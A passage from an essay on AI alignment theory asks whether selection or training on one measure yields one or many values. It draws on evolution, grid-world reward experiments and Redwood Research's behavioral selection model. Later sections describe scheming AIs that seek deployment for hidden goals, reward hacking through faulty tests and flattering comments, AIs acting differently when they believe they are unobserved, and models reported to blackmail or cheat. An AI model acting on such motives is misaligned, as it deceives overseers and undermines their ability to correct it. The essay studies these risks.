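The creature could instead be born with the concept of fitness and many facts about what promotes it. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible too, but natural selection modifies existing designs a little at a time and can't rebuild a brain around a new principle. Animals were learning from reward for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant effects. An animal can't foresee that fruit eaten in autumn will become fat that keeps it alive through winter, so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. But if sugar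 tastes good to it, it only has to learn where the fruit is.

In Yudkowsky's account, the rewards that evolved were tied closely to behaviour and only distantly to fitness. Rewards close to behaviour are easier to learn from. An animal might eat five thousand meals and breed five times. If only breeding brought a reward, the animal would get five signals, each a poor guide to which of a thousand meals had helped. A reward for taste gives it a signal at every meal.

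No single near-term event correlates with reproductive success in every part of life, so animals evolved rewards for eating, building nests, driving off competitors, helping siblings and having sex. Later, some human ancestors became able to reason about consequences in general, and used this ability to plan how to get what they already found rewarding. Adding planning to the existing rewards was a much smaller change than replacing them with a single desire for fitness. Yudkowsky called the outcome "a thousand shards of desire" fifteen years before Pope and Turner used the word "shard". Their shards form during one lifetime, but the variety Yudkowsky describes comes from rewards that evolved over millions of years.

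Nobody can rerun evolution to test this explanation. It also relies on two limits that might not last: early brains couldn't reason about fitness, and selection hasn't had time to rebuild them. Yudkowsky himself suggests that a billion more years of selection might produce creatures that want only to spread their genes.

In *On Evolved Values*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that with enough further selection our descendants, biological or artificial, will know that they simply value having more descendants. He reasons that a creature that values descendants directly can work out what to do in any environment, while one with a jumble of desires does well only where satisfying them happens to help it reproduce. If Hanson is right, we have many motives because selection for one measure has not yet gone on long enough in minds that can represent that measure.

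### Whether people want only pleasure

Contraception shows that people don't value sex only for reproduction, but they might still value it only for pleasure. Psychological hedonists hold that people ultimately desire just pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and that friends, music and even their children's welfare are means to these. On that view, selection for one measure produced many sources of pleasure but very few things that people value for their own sake.

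The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argue against hedonism in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. They consider parental care, which selection must have favoured strongly, and compare three designs for a parent. The first parent cares about the child's well-being for its own sake. The second cares only about pleasure and pain, but feels good when the child does well and bad when the child does badly. The third has both kinds of motive.

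Sober and Wilson judge each design by whether the trait was available for selection to act on, how reliably it leads the parent to help, and how much energy it takes to build and run. They see no reason to think that direct care was less available or needed more energy. But they think it is more reliable, and that a parent with both motives is more reliable than one motivated only by pleasure.

The philosopher Stephen Stich disputes Sober and Wilson's arguments in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006). Sober and Wilson say that a hedonistic parent will help a child only if believing the child is in trouble causes the parent pain. They argue that this link will sometimes fail, and that the pain must also be strong enough that the child's hunger bothers the parent more than missing a bowl of ice cream. Stich answers that fear has both problems. The sight of a tiger has to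 cause much more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Selection could have produced a simple desire to avoid danger, with no emotion in between, but it produced fear, and fear works well enough. Stich also credits Edouard Machery with the point that if a parent has several final desires, their strengths must also be set so that the desire to help the child usually wins.

Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives are more reliable than one. If each leads a parent to help 90% of the time, and they fail independently, a parent with both helps 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% of the time. But backups use resources, and evolution doesn't always provide them; people have only one heart and one liver. If a single motive already works 99% of the time, adding another of the same quality gains less than one percentage point, which may not justify the resources it uses. Stich says Sober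 and Wilson give no reason to think it would.

Stich thinks their best argument concerns what the hedonistic parent has to believe. She helps her child because she thinks she will feel bad if she doesn't. Evidence or a mistaken theory could undermine this belief about the world, and without it she would have no reason to help. A parent who simply wants the child to do well doesn't need that belief to have a reason to help.

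Stich replies that the mind also contains belief-like states that evidence hardly affects. A person's explicit opinions about grammar, for example, have no effect on the grammatical rules that guide their speech. If "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad" is a fixed state of this kind, a hedonistic parent helps as reliably as one who cares about the child directly, and selection would not favour direct care. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson haven't shown that parents aren't hedonists. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2013), he adds that it may be too early to look for an evolutionary explanation of final desires for other people's welfare, because it is far from clear that people have them.

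Stich's parent is an awkward case for the test of cutting the link, because the test requires the agent to know that the link is gone, and in her case that information reaches only part of her mind. If a harmless pill would remove her distress with less effort than helping, an ordinary hedonist in her place would take it and leave the child hungry. Stich's parent may believe all this about the pill and help anyway, because the fixed state doesn't respond to what she has learned. Stich would say that the parent wants to help only as a means to feeling better, but someone trying to predict her behaviour would do better to treat her as having a separate value.

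Whether humans have plural values doesn't depend entirely on this dispute. Stich mentions a broader form of egoism, on which people may want survival, wealth, power and prestige for their own sake. Such people would be selfish but still have several final values. Of the views discussed here, only hedonism could reduce people's final values to one or two.

### Searching for the best reward

Yudkowsky's explanation implies that a learner with limited abilities can reproduce more successfully if it gets rewards for things other than reproduction. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto tested an idea of this kind in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separated the fitness measure, which the experimenter uses to judge an agent's whole life, from the reward, which the agent learns from during its life. Designers usually treat the two as one. They then searched for the reward that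 led to the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

In the first experiment, each agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied from life to life. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

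The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers to the four combinations. This was the best:

| Agent's condition | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

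Agents were hungry nearly all the time, so the top two rows matter most. There, the best reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that outperformed the best fitness-only reward penalised thirst in this way. When the penalty was much larger, agents stayed well hydrated but didn't eat often enough.

The penalty probably helps because of how these agents learned. They kept a table estimating how much reward would follow each action in each situation, and updated one entry at a time. If only eating brings a reward, the agent learns nothing from its first drink, because the benefit comes several moves later, when it eats. Higher estimates have to spread back through the table from the food to the water, over many trips. With a penalty for thirst, a drink improves the agent's reward on the next step.

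The second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside two boxes, and an agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, or the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version penalized hunger by only 0.01 while one box was half open, compared with 0.05 in most other situations, so agents learned to go around opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, they began eating at once, while agents whose reward tracked fitness alone only then began learning what the boxes were for.

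In both experiments, the best reward for a limited learner differed from the measure the researchers were selecting for. This difference depends on the learner's limits, because with endless time and enough exploration, this learning method finds the best policy for whatever reward it gets. A reward only for eating would eventually have taught the agents to drink. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), which reviews later work, lists short lives and changing environments among the settings where researchers expect a search for better rewards to help.

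Extra rewards can also misfire. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded agents for curiosity and gave them a television whose channel they could change. The television could trigger the curiosity reward without helping the agents learn their task, roughly as ice cream can appeal to taste without being nutritious. It drastically slowed their learning, though some still learned the task.

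Each agent in the study by Singh and colleagues still received one number at a time as its reward. That number reflected both hunger and thirst, much as a developer's reward might be a weighted sum of test results and human approval. Thirst came to count because the researchers selected reward functions by how much the agents ate, not because a designer had decided to include it.

### Evolved rewards and learned values

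The thirst penalty applied in every environment, but each agent had to learn where the water was. Human motivation seems to have the same two stages. Over many generations, selection built circuits that respond to things such as sugar and smiles. During their life, each person learns from these responses, as the baby did with the juice, and comes to love particular foods and people.

| | Selection over generations | Learning within one life |
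|---|---|---|
| What changes | Inherited reward circuits | What the individual knows, wants and does |
| What guides the change | Inclusive fitness | The rewards that those circuits produce |
| In the grid world | The choice among 3,240 rewards | Each agent's estimates for its own grid |

Explaining rewards as movement towards bodily targets, as in the grid world with four needs, doesn't remove the first stage. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that such theories ultimately rely on evolution to explain where the targets come from.

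Learning can make new things rewarding, as it did with the trainer's sound for the dog, but it doesn't seem to explain exploration and play. Psychologists have found that people and animals do both even when neither has ever led to food or any other basic reward in their own lives. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution probably made exploration and play rewarding in themselves. On this view, some of the variety in human motives exists before learning begins.

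The human case therefore supports a more limited claim than people sometimes draw from it. Selection on one measure produced creatures with many rewards, which then learned many values from those rewards. A learner whose reward tracked one thing did not come to have many values at either stage. The pebble collector goes through only the second stage, learning. Researchers disagree about which stage AI training resembles, but a developer who trains one network on one reward has not first selected among thousands of reward functions.

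The pebble collector might still build a middle layer for itself. If boats regularly lead to pebbles, the sight of a boat may become rewarding. In a learner like those in the grid world, though, this reward fades when the link is gone. Suppose each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards what happens. If boats stop leading to pebbles and offer no other reward, the estimated value of boarding one falls by 10% each time, and after 20 trips it is about 12% of its old level. The evolved thirst penalty never fades during an agent's life, however little drinking does for its fitness. The human taste for sugar has likewise lasted in places where calories are no longer scarce.

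A learned reward could last if training stopped before the reward faded, as when developers release a finished network. The agent might then keep boarding boats, but perhaps only from habit or because it didn't know that anything had changed.

Singh and colleagues' experiment included agents whose reward depended only on the fitness measure, and these resemble the pebble collector more closely than people do. The researchers recorded how often the agents ate and how long they went without thirst. They couldn't find out whether such an agent would still visit the water after learning that it could now eat while thirsty, because the agent's table of estimates can't represent that fact separately from the habit of drinking.

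## Disputes over comparing evolution with training

People who compare evolution with AI training usually argue that evolution selected people for inclusive fitness, yet people don't aim at it, so an AI trained toward one goal may end up with a different one. Critics dispute that evolution had a single target, that people departed from it, and that evolution resembles training. Most of them want to know whether AI will be safe, but their arguments also bear on how many values a trained agent would have.

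### Whether evolution had one target

Kaj Sotala, whose writing on competing parts of the mind anticipated some of shard theory, thinks fitness is only a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait. Sotala's example is a breeder who selects moths for a light colour. One gene sets the colour, and each moth carries two copies, each either light or dark. The breeder lets every moth with two light copies reproduce, 75% of those with one of each, and 50% of those with two dark copies, some of which look light enough. Each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

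| Copies carried | Moths | Moths that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The 100 moths started with 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. Each version's fitness is the number of copies passed on per existing copy, which is 5,400 / 120 = 45 for light and 2,600 / 80 = 32.5 for dark.

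Sotala finds it strange to say that the breeder selected for fitness. The breeder selected for light moths, and the two figures measure how strongly. If the breeder had wanted dark moths and reversed the percentages, the light version would have had a fitness of 30 and the dark version 42.5. By definition, whichever version the breeder selects for has the higher fitness.

In nature, predators and climate do the selecting instead of a breeder, and different traits help an animal at different times. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became common because birds overlooked them, and light ones became common again when the pollution fell. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote. Once they have killed their rivals, the toxin only wastes energy, so selection favors bacteria that don't make it, and later those that don't make the antidote either. Making the toxin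 then becomes an advantage again, because no bacteria are protected from it. Sotala concludes that evolution selected for a long series of different traits and never optimized our ancestors for one thing.

Biologists disagree about whether selection maximizes fitness, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Ecology textbooks often assume that it does, while most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. Birch distinguishes four versions of the claim, including that populations settle only where their average fitness is highest and that selection always raises that average. Models contradict these two versions, especially when an organism's fitness depends on what its neighbours are like.

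Sotala cites a textbook example in which selection lowers the average number of seedlings per plant. Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Suppose that while bushes are common, a bush leaves 10 seedlings and a tree leaves 12. Once trees are common, a tree leaves only 7, because it uses energy to grow its trunk and stands in the shade of other trees, but a bush leaves only 4. Trees leave more seedlings than bushes at both stages, yet the average falls from 10 to 7. Birch suggests giving up the search for a universal principle and looking for the conditions under which selection did maximize fitness for particular traits.

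Birch's argument undermines the slogan that evolution optimized people for fitness, but it is consistent with selection having a constant criterion. The trees replaced the bushes by leaving more offspring, even as average fitness fell. Birch also discusses the claim that in a stable population each organism has whichever feasible traits maximize its own fitness. Ecologists who make this claim mean only that organisms behave as if trying to maximize fitness, so even if it were true, we could infer nothing from it about the organisms' motives.

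Sotala's critics also argue that, in the moth example, reproduction seems closer to being evolution's target than any colour does. When a breeder chooses a colour, that choice determines the moths' fitness, but in the wild a colour spreads because moths that have it leave more offspring. The critics add that reinforcement learning has shifting targets too. For example, a Go program that learns by playing against versions of itself may at first earn reward with a crude tactic, then stop earning it when its opponents learn the defence.

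Sotala replies that the Go program always gets its reward for winning, whereas selection first favours bacteria that make the toxin and later favours those that don't. A critic could answer that selection always favours the bacteria that reproduce most. Sotala's stronger point is that the rewards consistently shape the program towards one kind of outcome, a won position. The network can detect a won position, so training can build a drive towards winning. Early humans could detect food, rivals and infants, but nothing they could see or feel corresponded to inclusive fitness.

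If Sotala is right that people care about many things because evolution selected them to, then developers who always reward the same thing should get a system with fewer competing desires. Evolution would then be a case of many targets producing many values, much like training on a single reward formula that combines working code, pleasant answers and rule-following. Sotala is cautious about analogies and presents this one as weak evidence at most.

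A constant criterion wouldn't guarantee that an agent learns the goal its developers intended. An agent rewarded only for pebbles might come to want pale lumps on sand instead, but it would still want only one thing. Sotala could therefore be too optimistic that AI will share our goals but right that it will have fewer goals than we do.

### Whether people still want what selection favoured

Soares uses a series of imaginary offers to defend the claim that people don't maximize fitness. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that uses calculation to serve your fitness better than the enjoyment did. If you worry that this would put off potential partners, they will make you just enough more attractive to compensate. Anyone who wanted only to spread their genes would accept, but Soares would refuse and expects you would too. Soares also asks whether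 you would agree to be killed and replaced by a being that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible.

These offers work like the test of cutting the link between a thing and the purpose it seems to serve. Enjoyment of scenery may have evolved because it led people to safe places with plenty of food. If people know that a machine would find such places for them and still want to keep the enjoyment, they don't want it merely as a means to fitness.

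Sotala accepts that people don't reason about fitness, but rejects the stronger claim that modern behaviour has little to do with what evolution selected for. Selection favoured people who wanted sex and children, cared for their children and sought status. People still want all of these things, and most want them for their own sake.

Contraception is the usual example of humans departing from what evolution selected for, but Sotala points out that people limited their families long before it existed, sometimes by infanticide. According to an anthropology book that Sotala quotes, the Ache of Paraguay, who are foragers, killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom young children are a burden, also have far fewer children than neighbouring farmers, who can put them to work. Sotala infers that the desire for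 children has always competed with other desires, and that circumstances determine how much weight each one gets. Even now, 78% of people in a 2022 study had children or wanted them.

Critics reply that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. They add that many men could easily have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, yet hardly any do. Sotala answers that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection could not have favoured using them. This explains why men don't donate, but it also supports Soares, because a man who aimed at fitness could work out the advantage of donating without an inherited desire to do it.

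*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that people are at least partly aligned with what selection favours. In this context a gene is a unit of heredity, and it is passed on if the trait is passed on, whatever molecule carries it. An animal could keep extra copies of its DNA in every cell with few extra resources, but selection doesn't favour this. Most people want there to be future people who resemble them, which is roughly what selection does favour. This weakens another of Soares's examples, about whether parents would object if their children moved into computers and left their DNA behind, since those children might keep their parents' traits. It doesn't affect the offer about scenery.

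*Evolution Solved Alignment* counts human intelligence as an enormous success by evolution's standard. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that people with a stronger urge to reproduce might never have built the industrial societies in which populations grew so much. One reader objected that nobody could measure this, and that people now have far more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could. The size of a population also doesn't show what its members want. Chickens, for example, are extremely numerous, but nobody concludes that they aim at inclusive fitness.

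Soares and Sotala agree that people have several final values. Soares thinks these values depart from the single thing evolution selected for, while Sotala thinks they match several things it selected for. Human history is an example of one target leading to many values only on Soares's reading.

### Which process resembles training

Even if fitness was a single target, evolution may be the wrong process to compare with training. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that evolution shaped how people learn and their reward circuits, and that people then got their values from what they learned. If we knew exactly how someone's brain learned, what it found rewarding and what surroundings it learned in, knowing how it evolved would not help us predict that person's values. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score, so it changes the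 decision-making system directly, as learning changes a brain.

Pope also thinks human learning provides more evidence than evolution does. Billions of people have acquired values under different conditions, while humans evolved only once. Researchers can observe and experiment on people who are learning today, but have to guess at the pressures on our ancestors. Pope roughly estimated that beliefs about how training shapes values should rest 60% on human learning, 4% on evolution and 36% on other sources, such as economics and machine learning. He later said that after learning more about deep learning, he gave its results much more weight.

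Pope adds that selection could not have favoured people who valued inclusive fitness, because selection needs variation and no early human had the concept. A language model can have a concept of what its developers are rewarding, and Pope takes this difference as a reason to think that training could succeed where evolution failed. But the difference also removes one of the obstacles to single-mindedness, since training can strengthen a drive towards a goal that the network can represent.

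Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. They find it unsurprising that people can't predict the network's quirks from the outer goal alone. Learning within a lifetime seems much more predictable to them. For example, a child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

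Pope returned to the subject in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which compares ancestral and modern people to two separate training runs, because people today learn their values in modern surroundings. People often treat our ancestors' world as the training environment instead, and the modern world as the place where the trained system is used. On Pope's view, people like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, and developers can prevent an unwanted preference in an AI by not rewarding it.

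Critics reply that a reward may be a poor guide to what the developer wants, just as the taste for sugar and fat is now a poor guide to good nutrition. Some therefore compare evolution to the whole field of AI research, which tries out many designs and reward functions, and compare a lifetime of learning to one training run. On this view, the reward may differ from what the developers want, and the agent's values may also differ from the reward.

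Other writers prefer to compare training with selective breeding, because breeders, like developers, choose what to select for and under what conditions. Paul Christiano thinks that if people bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, the humans they bred would quite likely have those traits throughout the current range of human behaviour. He thinks that if the smartest of these friendly humans ran the programme carefully, it might not fail until abilities were far beyond those of present humans.

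Breeding can also go wrong. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist mentions insects that researchers selected for living in small groups. The insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. The optimist replies that a breeder who had thought carefully about the selection pressures could have foreseen these results.

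A tiger's orange coat is conspicuous to us, but its prey can't easily tell orange from green, so there was little evolutionary pressure against the colour. A developer's tests similarly put no pressure on traits that don't affect the results, so an agent could keep several drives that nobody had tested for. But a lack of pressure only allows such drives to survive, so something else has to create them.

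Breeding starts with an animal that already has many values, so the breeder doesn't have to create them. A sheepdog's desire for food, play and company, unlike its desire to herd sheep, was already present in its wolf ancestors. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out that breeding works only with traits already present in the wild animal and is too slow to build new ones from nothing. Breeding is therefore a better comparison for training a language model that has already absorbed human motives from text than for training a network that starts from random parameters.

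### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the comparison with natural selection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow AI systems without understanding the thinking that develops inside them. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes their conclusion, "You don't get what you train for," which is also the title of a chapter in the book.

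In that chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens studying early humans. The aliens might work out that people would crave sugar, fat and salt, but they still wouldn't predict ice cream, because bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits the description just as well. They also wouldn't expect people to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet but isn't nourishing. Yudkowsky and Soares think the path from training to an AI's preferences will be just as complicated, and that the preferences will be "practically impossible to predict".

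Some of the book's defenders say that the comparison with evolution was never meant to prove this by itself, and that it shows the path is complicated. The book adds that many of the complications will be hard for developers to spot and fix, and that some will appear only after an AI has reflected on its own preferences or built other AIs.

The book's online supplement cites evidence from existing models, including a model that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of "alien drives" in these cases. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and praise Hitler, so the evidence fits human drives better. They also object that the theory makes no clear predictions that anyone could test in advance. If they are right about the drives, a language model could have plural values, but many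 of them might come from human writing rather than from reward.

The philosopher Will MacAskill objects that developers have advantages evolution lacked. They can test an AI in a wide range of situations, shape it in finer detail, partly inspect its workings and train away any general desire for power. A defender of the book answered that these are mostly ways to find and correct problems, while the comparison is about what a single run of training produces. The defender thinks the odd behaviour of existing models shows that the corrections don't yet work well.

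*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution produces an inherited design, whereas training produces an individual mind. Genes could hardly guarantee that every adult, whatever their upbringing, would value something as abstract as fitness. The AI equivalent would be choosing a network's architecture and training settings and hoping that these alone would give it the right values, which nobody is trying to do. The paper also holds that direct evidence about trained models now outweighs any broad analogy, just as reports from a particular war are a better guide to its casualties than the average for all wars.

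### One premise, opposite lessons

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce an agent that aims at it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this, and Turner used human evolution to make the same point about reward. In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist claims to have refuted the idea that systems trained on a reward will pursue it. The optimist agrees that the idea is dumb and hopes the pessimist can talk its believers out of it.

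Yudkowsky and Soares think people can hardly predict what a trained agent will aim at other than the training signal. Pope would predict it by looking at which experiences were rewarding and what they reinforced. For example, Pope expects that someone who grew up loving dogs probably won't want a future without them, even if that person becomes very powerful. The optimist in the dialogue thinks that aliens could have foreseen that technologically advanced humans would care about sex, sugar and fun.

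The aliens in the book can predict a taste for sweet and fatty food but not ice cream, so the two sides are partly talking about different levels of detail. Detail matters a great deal for safety, because a small error in a powerful AI's goals could be disastrous. It matters less for predicting how many values an agent will have, just as someone could predict that a child will come to love several people and several pastimes without knowing which ones.

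The optimist also argues that evolution gave very sparse feedback, which left many drives possible, while developers can narrow the possibilities by specifying billions of examples of what they want. This describes pretraining well, since a language model learns from every word it tries to predict, but it fits reinforcement learning less well when a long response earns only one number at the end.

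Showing that an agent's values will be predictable doesn't show that it will have several of them. Pope thinks trained values are fairly predictable and Soares doesn't, but both expect training to produce several drives. Sotala is closer to Pope on predictability, but gives a reason to expect fewer drives when the criterion stays constant.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, describes Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's view that AI systems have no reason to develop a human-like drive for dominance, since they did not evolve by natural selection. *The Selfish Machine* notes that others find this view falsely reassuring. Similar reasoning suggests that if much of the variety in human motives comes from evolved rewards, an agent trained on one measure may lack that variety too.

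The three comparisons differ from the pebble collector in ways that matter for plurality.

| Process | What guides the changes | What exists beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Reproduction, through many changing traits | Animals with inherited drives |
| Learning in one human life | Inborn rewards for many things | A brain with inborn reward circuits |
| Selective breeding | Whatever the breeder selects for | An animal with many drives |
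| Training the pebble collector | The number of pebbles collected | A network with random parameters |

If Sotala's critics are right that selection had a single criterion, human evolution refutes the claim that a single criterion must produce a single aim. But none of the three comparisons shows that the pebble collector would come to value anything besides pebbles.

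## Whether many learned drives would last or give way to one

An agent could lose its variety of drives in two ways. During training, a drive that leads to reward in every situation might displace drives that lead to reward only in certain situations. Later, an agent that notices its drives conflict might reason its way to fewer of them, a possibility Soares raised about an AI trained to make diamonds.

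### How motives gain influence

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describe the pressure during training. They picture a trained AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what it does, such as the trash robot's rule for grabbing trash. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions would change, across all the situations it meets, if the pattern were removed. Reinforcement learning increases the influence of patterns whose behaviour earns reward.

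In this model, a motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI expects to bring about a certain result. The definition is loose enough to include a motive for closing every bracket in a piece of code. It can fit any AI, because one can credit the AI with a separate motive for each action it takes in each situation. We therefore can't use it to determine how many final values an agent has, and utility functions have the same limitation. The model is still useful for predicting which motives training will strengthen.

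The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose there are ten tests, one of which can be passed only with a wrong answer, and the reward model awards up to 5 points, partly for flattering comments in the code.

| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 9 | 3 | 12 |
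| Passed tests | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Passed tests and a high score from the reward model | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Paperclips in ten years' time, for which developers must first release it | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Correct code, which the developers wanted, comes last. The bottom three rows earn the same reward, so selection favours them equally. They are examples of the three kinds of motive that Mallen and Shlegeris expect training to favour most.

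### Three kinds of highly selected motive

A fitness-seeker is an AI that aims to be reinforced, selected or deployed, or aims at a close cause of these. An AI that wants reward is one kind, but fitness-seekers can want other things. Suppose developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even though the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An AI that wants to keep its influence over future behaviour would refuse, to avoid revealing its motives. The two may behave identically in ordinary training. An AI that wanted both reward and influence for their own sake would have two values.

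The agent that wants paperclips is a schemer, because it seeks to be selected as a means to a distant goal. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a schemer could scheme for one goal in some situations and a different goal in others, though people often assume its goal is the same everywhere.

The agent that wants both passed tests and a high score from the reward model has a mixture of narrower drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. Some of these drives may be permanent but rarely relevant. An AI might always want to pass faulty tests, for example, but act on this only when there are faulty tests to pass. Other drives may be active only in some contexts, so that the AI cares about passing tests when it codes but not when it chats. Researchers could tell these apart by giving the AI a chance, during a chat, to make its next coding test easier. Only an AI with a permanent drive to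 pass tests would have a reason to take it.

An agent can earn the most reward whether it has one final value or several, and other features of training determine which it develops.

### Why varied training favours general motives

The main argument against a mixture of very narrow drives is that each one is useless outside its own training environment. Suppose an AI trains in 100 environments, each with its own scoring rule. It could learn 100 narrow drives, such as adding flattering comments in one environment and keeping answers under 50 words in another. Or it could learn one general motive, to find out what earns reward and do it. If both approaches work and each success strengthens whatever produced it, one success in each environment strengthens the general motive 100 times and each narrow drive once.

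In a 101st environment, none of the narrow drives helps. If the AI can still work out what will score well, the general motive earns the reward and training strengthens it again. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn, since a rule of grammar helps a model predict almost every text and a memorised sentence helps with only one. A reader of their essay replied that language models do memorise some passages, and that larger models may memorise a larger share of their training text. Bigger networks might likewise have room for more narrow drives.

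*Physics of RL* found that varied tasks could make reasoning about reward dominant, but this finding relies on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that reasoning about reward gets better results, on average, than the narrow skills do. The second is that what the AI learns about using this reasoning in one environment carries over to others at least as well as narrow skills do. A reader objected that thinking about reward may add nothing to a skill the AI already has, in which case training would not favor the extra thinking.

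Strengthening a general motive doesn't automatically weaken the narrow ones. When both favour the same action, one success can strengthen both. If a narrow drive already succeeds every time, all attempts get the same reward, and an algorithm like GRPO changes nothing. The general motive would then grow mostly in unfamiliar environments, while older drives persisted where they worked. A narrow drive is more likely to disappear if it sometimes lowers reward, because training then acts against it directly.

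The general motive need not be about reward. Variety also favours the pebble collector's drive towards round pebbles, because that drive works on every coast.

### What could keep a mixture in place

Training may not be varied in the relevant sense. Developers might use only a handful of scoring methods across thousands of tasks, and then a handful of drives would be enough to earn nearly all the reward. Suppose that of the 100 environments, tests score 50, a reward model scores 30 and written rules score 20. At first the AI acts on the general motive in 1% of its attempts and on a suitable narrow drive in 10%, and both always succeed. With one attempt per environment, training strengthens each drive this many times on average:

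| | General motive | Narrow drives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scoring rules | 1 | 0.1 each |
| Three scoring methods | 1 | 5 for tests, 3 for the reward model, 2 for the rules |

The narrow drives in the second row are still fairly broad. An AI that pursued all three for their own sake would have plural values, though the developers would have put those values into the scoring.

Narrow drives are also faster. An AI that wants to pass tests can start on them immediately, while a reward-seeker must first work out that passing tests earns reward. Speed matters when developers penalise long answers, and because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before each token. However, a fitness-seeker could use the same quick habits and override them only when they stop serving its goal. Speed is therefore a better argument for narrow habits than for narrow final values.

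Mallen and Shlegeris also doubt that training will ever produce the motives that earn the most reward. Like the robot that never presses its button, many current models probably finish training without trying some tricks that would have raised their reward. An AI that developers catch and penalise a few times for one kind of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model will predict little if training is this sensitive to its early steps.

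A model that learned in pretraining to act like a helpful person already has the motives that go with that role, and reinforcement learning may leave them largely intact. Mallen and Shlegeris expect pretraining's influence to shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning. Even then, a motive that earns less than the maximum reward could survive if other drives raise the agent's total. The agent that wants correct code earns 12, but it can earn 15 if it also picks up small drives to satisfy faulty tests and add flattering comments. It would then have one large value and perhaps two small ones.

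In later work for Redwood Research, Mallen also expects mixed motives. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) describes current models' misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking. Mallen thinks much of the danger comes from AIs that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign.

The balance within such a mixture could depend on whether the AI thinks it is in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers an AI whose drive to score well weakens as it becomes more confident that it is no longer in training. Suppose that drive has a strength of 10 multiplied by the probability that the AI is in training, while a drive towards honesty has a constant strength of 3. The drive to score well is then stronger at a probability of 90% (9 to 3), but honesty is stronger at 10% (3 to 1). Training puts some pressure on AIs to behave as if they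 were always in training, because an AI that wrongly thinks it has been released may try less hard and lose reward. This pressure may be weak if the AI is never as sure of its release during training as it will be afterwards.

### Trading with an agent whose weights shift

Drives that survive training may still conflict. The agent from the start of the discussion weighs accomplishment more heavily at work and companionship more heavily at home. Given a choice between tickets for two Saturday outings, it prefers the more challenging outing when it is at work and the more sociable one when it is at home.

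Suppose an agent holds ticket A on Sunday evening. On Monday a dealer at work offers to swap it for ticket B for £1, and the agent accepts. That evening a dealer at home offers to swap B back for A for another £1, and the agent accepts again. If this happens every working day, by Friday evening the agent has the ticket it started with and £10 less. This is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards, even though it preferred each trade at the time.

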